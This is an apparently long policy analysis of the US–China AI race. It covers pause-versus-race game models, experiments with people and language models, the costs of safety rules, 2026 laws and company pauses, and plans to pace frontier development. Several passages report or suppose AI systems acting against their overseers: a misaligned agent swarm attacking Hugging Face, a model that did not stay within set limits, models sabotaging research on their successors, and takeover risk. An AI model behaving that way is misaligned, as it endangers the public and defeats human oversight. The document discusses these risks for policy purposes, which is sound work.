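Let C be how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too once C is above about 1.59. If the rival races, pausing is better only once C is above about 8.86. Both states therefore race when C is below the first threshold, and each pauses whatever the other does when C is above the second. Between the two, each state does better by matching its rival, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the rival to pause.

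How much trust a state needs varies widely within that range. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that its rival will too. When C is 5, a 20% chance is enough. Two governments could therefore agree that they were in a trust game and still disagree about whether to pause.

The thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. The table below changes one at a time and keeps the two states level.

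| Assumption changed | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 5% risk from racing | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |
| 30% risk from racing | C above 0.6 | C above 21.3 |

In the last two rows, a higher risk from racing makes a joint pause easier to justify, as expected, but surprisingly makes a pause against a racing rival much harder to justify. This happens because the model ties speed to risk, so a state that takes twice the risk also gains twice the advantage. If racing added danger but little speed, the case for pausing alone would be considerably stronger.

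A lead adds a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. If one state is ahead by 0.3, twice what a rival gains by skipping precautions, it does best to pause whether the follower races or pauses. The follower still races unless C is above about 3.9. If only the follower races, it has an 18% chance of winning, so the chance of catastrophe is about 3%, compared with 15% when both race.

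A smaller lead makes a joint pause harder than no lead does. With a lead of 0.1, the follower races against a pausing leader until C reaches about 2.8, compared with 1.6 when the two are level. The follower is less likely to win by playing safe, so it gives up less by racing. Stafford and colleagues found something similar about capable followers.

Roussel and colleagues base their rough figure of 15% on surveys of AI researchers, such as one in which at least 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But the 15% in the model should measure only the extra risk from racing, and those surveys asked about the risk from advanced AI in general. If careful development would also carry a 10% risk, racing would add much less than 15 points.

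Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not whether the people who would order a pause in Washington or Beijing put C at 1 or at 10.

The model also ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own. In that case, a leader that paused, worked safely and won would still have to worry about a careless system arriving a few months later.

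### What happens when people play the race

Modellers assume that states calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people in a simple race instead. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

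A player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

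In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both therefore do much better by playing safe. But each player still has a strong incentive to cut corners once, because a player who chooses Unsafe in a single round against a careful opponent wins the whole prize at little risk, and can expect about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%.

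Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often. They found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 people, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. When players were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

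The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). The rules of the game could also explain it. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra points without worrying about one. A state that falls behind in a real race can't do that, because a loss of control would harm it whether it won or not.

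The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads by imitation than that falling behind causes it. Even this is uncertain, because nobody randomly assigned the opponents' behaviour. Most participants also had little in common with the people who make AI policy. (Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute.)

In August, the same two researchers and several others repeated the game with language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) reports that people chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The rates for the seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices were quite different from people's. Human players varied much more from one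 another than most of the models did.

Small changes to the instructions could matter more than the rules. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive running their company liked or disliked risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It also isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same full test for the seven models, which may have done better. Either way, the models' choices are weak evidence of how a government would behave.

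### Where the models disagree, and the numbers they need

In all three models that include a measure of hostility or of the winner's gains, states take fewer risks, or at least no more, when losing would hurt them less. This is another reason for a leader to avoid talk of permanent superiority.

The models differ most when two states are level. If both states know they are level, D is zero, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a safety level of zero for any enmity above zero. Roussel and colleagues find that two level states will pause together if a catastrophe would be bad enough. They suggest that this is partly because their model lets C exceed 1, but Armstrong and colleagues' scale already allows for that. Enmity compares the harm from losing with the harm from a catastrophe, so in Roussel and colleagues' terms it equals W/(1 + C). If W = 1 and a catastrophe is nine times as bad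 as a safe win is good (C = 9), enmity is 0.1, and the formula still gives a safety level of zero.

The two models differ in the choices they allow. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can guarantee a win by cutting safety slightly more than its rival, so the teams keep undercutting each other until no safety is left. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can only pause fully or accept a 15% risk, and even a state that races alone wins just 82% of the time. Real competition is probably somewhere in between, because developers can make small cuts, such as skipping one round of tests, but no small cut guarantees a win. A rule with a clear limit would leave no room for small cuts, which would bring states closer to Roussel and colleagues' model.

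Governments can't look up most of the numbers they would need. They can estimate a lead in months, but D is that lead divided by the time full safety would take, which nobody knows. A six-month lead would be enough for full safety at any level of enmity if full safety took six months, but D would be 0.1 if it took five years. Enmity is also a matter of judgement, and it depends on how leaders see it, including what each thinks the other believes. The harm assigned to a catastrophe depends on what would happen and how much weight leaders give to future generations.

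The blogger niplav has tried to fill in such inputs informally with a Monte Carlo estimate, which draws each uncertain number at random from a plausible range many times and averages the results. This accounts for uncertainty better than picking a single value for each input, but the average can depend heavily on the extremes of the ranges. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, only the average of C matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 95% chance that a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe win is good, and a 5% chance that it would be 200 times as bad. The average is about 11, so the government should pause even against a rival that races. If the worst case is 100 times as bad instead, the average falls to about 6, and the government should pause only if it trusts its rival to some degree.

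## Which safety measures can a state adopt while its rivals keep going?

A government can compare safety measures even without knowing how long full safety would take or how bad a catastrophe would be. It can ask how much of its lead it would lose by adopting a measure, whether the measure helps if the rival doesn't follow, and whether outsiders can see that companies comply.

Most safety measures help even if the rival ignores them. An audit of an American company makes an accident in the United States less likely whatever China does. It doesn't reduce the risk of an accident in China, and a state acting alone can do little about that risk.

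Visible compliance matters because a government can't enforce a rule if it can't tell who is breaking it. It also matters in a trust game, where a rival may hold back if it sees the state doing so, but can't tell hidden restraint from racing.

| Measure | Cost in lead | Helps if the rival doesn't follow? | Can outsiders see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and incident disclosure | Almost none | Yes | Partly, since a company can hide an incident |
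| Testing before release | None to a few weeks | Yes, but not for models used only inside the company | Yes, if an independent body runs the tests |
| Outside audits | Little | Yes | Yes, if the auditors get full access |
| Security against theft | None to several weeks, but it protects the rest of the lead | Yes | Only through inspections, or after a theft |
| Compute reserved for safety research | Grows with the share reserved | Yes, if the research succeeds | Only from company records |
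| Held releases | Mostly sales and users | Until somebody else releases the same ability | Yes, except for use inside the company |
| Limits on training | Up to a month for each month | Yes, against accidents at home | Hard to see without access to data centres |

Unlike most safety measures, better security can preserve more of a country's lead than it uses up. A rival that steals a company's best model catches up at once. Suppose a country is six months ahead and delays all its frontier work by six weeks to protect its models better. The delay uses up about a quarter of the lead, but makes up for that if it lowers the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by about 25 percentage points. Many security improvements require no delay.

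Withholding a model from release helps for a limited time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that Anthropic and the Trump administration tried to restrict access to Claude Mythos, but experts soon realised that other companies had similar capabilities or would shortly. The time defenders had to repair their software depended on how soon a competitor would release a similar model, and that competitor could easily be another American company.

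### The estimate of 1–2%

To reach his figure of 1–2% of training costs in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander starts with the budgets of two non-profit groups that test models for dangerous abilities, about $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work at higher salaries. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet trained when he wrote, to cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

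People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety campaigners might ask for next.

If America can train a model ten times as large as China's best, and safety rules make its training runs 2% more expensive, the same money buys about 2% less training. America's advantage then falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

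Alexander treats a tenfold compute advantage as equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, raising costs by a fraction x shortens the lead by T × log₁₀(1 + x), where T is one to two years.

| Added to training costs | Compute advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
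| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

These estimates of the losses are probably too high. America has at least ten times China's compute but is only about half a year ahead in released models, so a tenfold advantage may be worth less time than Alexander assumes.

The same formula applies to compute that a company sets aside. Reserving a tenth of all American compute for safety research would leave nine times as much compute as China has for everything else, and would set American AI development back by two and a half to five weeks. That delay is significant, but the country would get a good deal of safety research in return.

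Alexander considers a case where his 1% estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such burdens. Training costs would then double, which might change the outcome of a close race. So his conclusion holds for the rules he examined, but not for any number of them. The 1% is also a guess by people he doesn't name, about laws that mainly require companies to publish documents, run tests and report the results.

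He compares this loss with the effect of selling chips to China, which he says could reduce the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the formula above, the sales would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months, far more than any safety law he discusses would. The comparison is a fair reply to people who oppose safety rules because of China but support the sales.

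He also thinks safety rules might help America in the race. Secure data centres keep out spies as well as containing AI systems, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent the panic that could follow an accident. IFP shares this worry and cites a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of what frightened politicians might do.

### When the cost is time

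A two-month hold uses up half of a four-month lead, or a third of a six-month lead, even if it costs little money. Alexander's sources included delay in their 1% figure, but they can't have meant delays this long.

The effect of a hold depends on what the company stops doing. If every American company stops training, a rival that keeps going catches up by a month for each month of the hold. But if a company only keeps a finished model off the market, its researchers can still use that model to build the next one. The company loses customers and the country puts AI to use later, but the country's best systems stay as far ahead as before.

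President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI set off a dispute over how long such a hold should be. An earlier draft called for voluntary review of models up to 90 days before release, and people in the industry wanted about two weeks, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The signed order lets companies give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days. If all work stopped during the review, 90 days would use up half of a six-month lead, 30 days a sixth, and two weeks a thirteenth. Because research continues during the review, the lead shrinks by much less.

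The officials who drafted the order still tried to avoid anything that looked like a government licence for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* calls the order "largely toothless".

Testing before release does little to slow a company's research because it doesn't cover models used only inside the company, but this also means it misses some of the danger. A rule about releases wouldn't have applied to the internal model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. A rule that covered internal models would protect better against loss of control, but it could slow the research that keeps a company ahead.

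### What companies gave up in 2026

In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

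The change supports the objection that delay is the real drawback. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, which take little time, and abandons the promise that might have delayed Anthropic by months. The change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that industry-led standards could "disappear at the whim of a handful of increasingly powerful CEOs".

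Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work within months. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September. If every American company had stopped all its training for those two weeks, the pause would have used up about 8% of a six-month lead, but the other companies did not have to stop.

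OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

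Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August. It stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Later in the autumn, it delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks, which hurt the company far more than the country.

American competitors were in the best position to gain from the pauses. Google released several frontier models while OpenAI was holding one back, though Google might have released them anyway. Estimates of the American lead were about the same in December as in August, so there is no sign that China gained. Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands* reported that, before OpenAI announced its August pause, American officials were already warning that Chinese companies were quickly closing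 the gap. The pauses therefore can't have caused those warnings.

This is only weak evidence that a country loses little ground to its rivals when its companies pause. The estimates use different methods, and they compare released models. A training run that a company delayed in September may not affect its released models until the following year. The year's experience does suggest that a country with several leading companies loses little ground if one of them pauses briefly. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if all of them paused.

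The companies would prefer not to pause alone. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the firm was considering slowing down and hoped its rivals would do the same, The Straits Times reported. Amodei wrote that the most effective method was regulation of every frontier AI company in the United States, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. (Whether a government should order such a slowdown is the subject of the next section.)

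### What democracies have enacted

Most of the new laws use the least burdensome measures in the table. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adds transparency, safety and reporting duties from January 2027. Illinois has enacted SB 315. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

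None of the measures described here stops a company from training a model. Alexander estimates that such rules shorten a lead by days at most, but they also leave out much. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack, the most serious known incident of the year. Both laws require companies' published plans to cover models used internally, but neither requires anything specific about automated AI research.

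The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the large models behind chatbots. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers of the most capable models must test them for safety, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The rules also cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so a Chinese competitor there bears the same costs, though one that stays out of Europe avoids them.

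The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year in which the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a set of recommendations to Congress and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models used only inside the company. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. A law like this would have covered much of what state laws missed in July, and the 72-hour reports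 would barely reduce the country's lead over its rivals.

The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

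The trade group CCIA wants one national standard. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, though this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. This is a reasonable objection to dozens of different laws on how people may use AI, but a weaker one to a few duties for companies that spend billions on training.

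Alexander similarly worries much more about laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024 than about safety tests at a few developers. That law would have made many schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. He argues that China hopes to win by putting AI to use, so rules that discourage adoption could help it more than safety tests would. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one based on telling people when AI helps make decisions about them.

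Other people fear that a national law would leave states unable to respond to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objects to a federal proposal to override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he says in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Congress may now become more willing to regulate. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some Democrats want much more than incident reports. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari called in late November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and said that it couldn't wait until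 2027.

### "A deep second position"

Rivalry with China has shaped the American debate from the start. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump said his administration was considering controls but had to balance them against staying ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). In September he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

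The next day Trump described criticism of AI as a "sick conspiracy" that only pleased China. Vice President JD Vance said so many AI companies were begging for regulation that it felt "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. His suspicion is reasonable when a large company asks for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. But requiring incident reports and audits from only the largest developers would mainly burden the companies asking for regulation.

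Later that month, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures as mostly voluntary, such as internal and external safety audits, though the accord leaves room for later regulation. Audits could improve safety without reducing the lead much. But a company can ignore its auditors without breaking the law, so the accord is vulnerable to the kind of change Anthropic made in February.

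In November, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind "guardrails". He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but didn't want rules that would put America in "a deep second position" behind China (Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also said, wrongly, that China had no guardrails (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). China has rules on incident reports and model outputs, though they cover loss of control much less.

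Taken literally, Trump's condition allows many safety measures. A law that delays a country by a few days can't push it into second place, let alone a deep second, if it is half a year ahead. Even a one-month hold on all training would leave America well in front. Among the measures in the table, only long limits on training, or a reserved share of compute so large that it cut deeply into training, could erase the whole lead.

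But he may not mean it literally. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A domestic incident law isn't international regulation, so he could support one without contradicting himself. He hadn't named a specific rule he would accept.

His administration also opposes regulation but intervenes in the industry case by case, which creates major uncertainty, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). In June, for example, the Department of Commerce began to require export licences for certain Anthropic models. Clear safety rules could delay companies less than this approach does, because a company can schedule a known 30-day review but can't plan for an intervention without written rules.

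### Building faster while preparing to slow down

In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published a package of 23 recommendations that combines faster building with safety measures. The package responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

The building half of the package would give America more power stations and data centres, tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and help companies stop rivals from copying their models. The safety half includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and work on verification methods. Security against theft belongs to both halves, because it protects America's lead and keeps dangerous models away from criminals.

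IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if AI never automates much research. It also wanted them to target only serious and irreversible harms, spread existing AI as quickly as possible, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. The condition about cautious companies and countries is close to requiring that a measure make sense even if rivals don't adopt it.

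Some of the most useful proposals would cost the companies almost nothing. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the AI companies. Taxpayers would pay for this, and the sum is about 0.1–0.3% of what Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost. CAISI could also subsidise computing power for companies' alignment teams, making it easier for companies to reserve some for safety.

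IFP wants CAISI to work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, and what should happen if a company does that research. The government would then encourage the company to move researchers and chips from that work to safety research or to products for customers. IFP doesn't recommend slowing down now, and it expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today if companies made this shift.

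A state that waits for a threshold before acting avoids guarding against a danger that may never come, but somebody has to notice when a company crosses it. The best signs would be how much of a company's research AI systems do, how often people check that work, and how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. IFP wants companies to publish such figures voluntarily, not under a legal requirement, but a company close to the threshold would have a good reason to withhold them.

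The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June that IFP supports, would fill part of this gap. Companies would have to report an internal model that showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These reports would alert the government to a new ability but wouldn't show how much a company relied on it from month to month. CAISI's staff inside the companies might find that out if they had access to the right records.

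The part of the plan that could set the US back begins once a company crosses the threshold. IFP thinks the US government could probably enforce limits on American companies today by threatening legal action, but that this might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. It therefore wants to develop verification before anyone needs it. If dangerous automation arrives before verification is ready, the US will have to decide whether to slow its own companies without knowing what Chinese companies are doing.

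## Can a leading state slow down and still stay ahead?

A leading state can slow its own companies without waiting for verification or an agreement with its rival. The government lets the companies work at full speed until their systems approach the most dangerous stage, then slows them down while researchers work on alignment. If the rival draws near, it lets them speed up again. Supporters call this "spending a lead." If it works, the leader's systems are safer and still arrive first.

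The AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan of this kind, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026 in response to the July letter from employees of American AI companies. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees asked only for the tools to slow automated AI research, not for an immediate slowdown.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it more effective and reduce its drawbacks. It is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

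### How long could America stop?

The AI Futures Project thinks America could stop for about twice the length of its lead over China without falling behind. It puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped. Chinese companies rely partly on distillation and on methods that American researchers discovered, so they would progress more slowly if there was nothing new to copy.

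ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from an IFP estimate. IFP calculated that America's 16-fold compute advantage should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that China recovers about half of that lead through distillation. ChinaTalk thinks China also gains in other ways, such as when a company waits a few months and buys training data for a fraction of what American companies paid. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work at all.

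These figures are judgements. Nobody has seen what Chinese companies can do without American models to learn from, and IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps them.

If China would need twelve months to cover about six months of progress, it would be moving at about half of America's present speed. If America then slowed to half speed, it might lose ground only gradually, but if it stopped, it would lose its whole lead in a year. China could also speed up if its own AI systems started to automate research. The AI Futures Project thinks America could gain a year or so at most by slowing down alone.

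A shortage of chips makes it harder for China to sprint. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. But Huawei expected to be able to make about 750,000 chips this year, so Beijing could meet Liang's request with about a quarter of them. The shortage therefore does more to limit the number of Chinese companies that can sprint than to hold back a single company with government backing.

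American companies are also making their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that new protections have cut the data distillers can collect by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections keep working, America's lead should grow whether or not the country slows down. Slowing down would then do less to hold China back, because China would already be learning less from American models.

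America also can't safely use the full year. If its companies need two months to get back to full speed, and its estimate of China's progress could be off by three months, it would have to restart after seven months. Public releases are a poor guide to when to restart. ChinaTalk estimates that they understate the American lead by about two months, because American companies often keep their best systems private for longer than Chinese companies do. If Chinese companies start doing the same, America could restart too late.

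### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project would start by temporarily halting all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce this by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They would keep earning money but couldn't train anything new. The halt is meant to last only until a better system is ready.

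The next option would require a company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it must publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors working inside the companies, with the same access as privileged employees, would check these shares. Interviews with whistleblowers might replace the auditors if penalties were harsh enough.

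A company could cheat by having an outside firm run its model and sell back the results as training data. That computing power would count as customer use even though it helped build the next model. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

The share for safety research is harder to enforce because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a regulator to separate the two. Its plan would require companies to publish their results and nearly all of their code, so a company that used this share to make its models more capable would bear the full cost while its competitors also benefited. But a company may avoid using its best methods in safety experiments if it has to publish them. The plan would therefore let companies ask to keep some details private, and the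 share would start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the system worked.

A rough calculation shows how much of its lead America would lose under these shares. Suppose companies in both countries now use half their computing power for research on capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so American companies would have the equivalent of 10% for capabilities, a fifth of what they had before. America's advantage would fall from 16 times to 3.2 times. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, so a 3.2-fold advantage would be worth about five and a half. If China still closed half of that gap through copying, America would keep a lead of a little under three months. This fits ChinaTalk's view that America would lose a chunk of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

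Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could make companies wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The newest model a company could use for research would then be about 1.7 times less capable than its best one if capability doubles every year, and eight times less capable if it doubles every three months. Because the rule has little effect unless progress is fast, people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. The rule also delays when a model could sabotage research on its successor.

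Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. Testing and monitoring would ideally be exempt, but a company could then describe other work as testing. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

The last option limits risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A company could meet the limit in whatever way worked best, for example by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved or by choosing a design that was safer but ten times less efficient. It could also go faster when it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

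Companies would have a strong reason to pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove in either case because the assessments depend on judgement, whereas a false report about computing power is easier to expose.

In August, the AI Futures Project thought a risk limit was probably the best option if assessors could make it work. By December it preferred caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Caps seem sensible for now, because auditors can count chips, but nobody has an accepted way to measure the chance of a takeover.

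### Is 1% a month the right limit?

In the AI Futures Project's example of the risk limit, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating the top human experts. Assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%. They think the limit could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. The project stresses that it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

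It says that with three leading companies, a total risk of 40% means an average of roughly 1% a month for each. If r is each company's monthly risk and the dangerous stage lasts m months, the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^(3m). Over 18 months, a total of 40% does give a monthly risk of about 0.94%. But the stage would last 18 months at full speed, and the limit is meant to make it last longer. If the slowdown adds a year, each company's monthly risk has to be about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%.

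| Length of the dangerous stage | Monthly risk per company for a 40% total | Total risk at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (full speed) | 0.94% | 42% |
| 30 months (one extra year) | 0.57% | 60% |
| 42 months (two extra years) | 0.40% | 72% |

If the monthly risk limit stayed at 1% and companies used all of it, a two-year slowdown would be almost as dangerous as no slowdown. Extra time makes AI safer only if the risk per month falls faster than the number of months grows. The 75% risk at full speed is about 2.5% a month for each company. To bring the total risk down to 40% with a year's slowdown, companies would have to cut monthly risk by more than three quarters. A government that used such a limit should therefore also limit the total risk, and tighten the monthly limit if the slowdown lasted longer than planned.

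The calculation also leaves out Chinese companies, which might still be racing. Even a 1% monthly limit is very lax by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and an AI takeover would be far worse than a plane crash.

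### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps build its successors, though Epoch AI's tests had found no such speed-up by August. He also fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

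He opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now he wants an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels.

In the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluators would check that each company kept its safety promises and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Amodei says some forms of the second step, coordination among companies in democracies, would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on being able to check that they comply.

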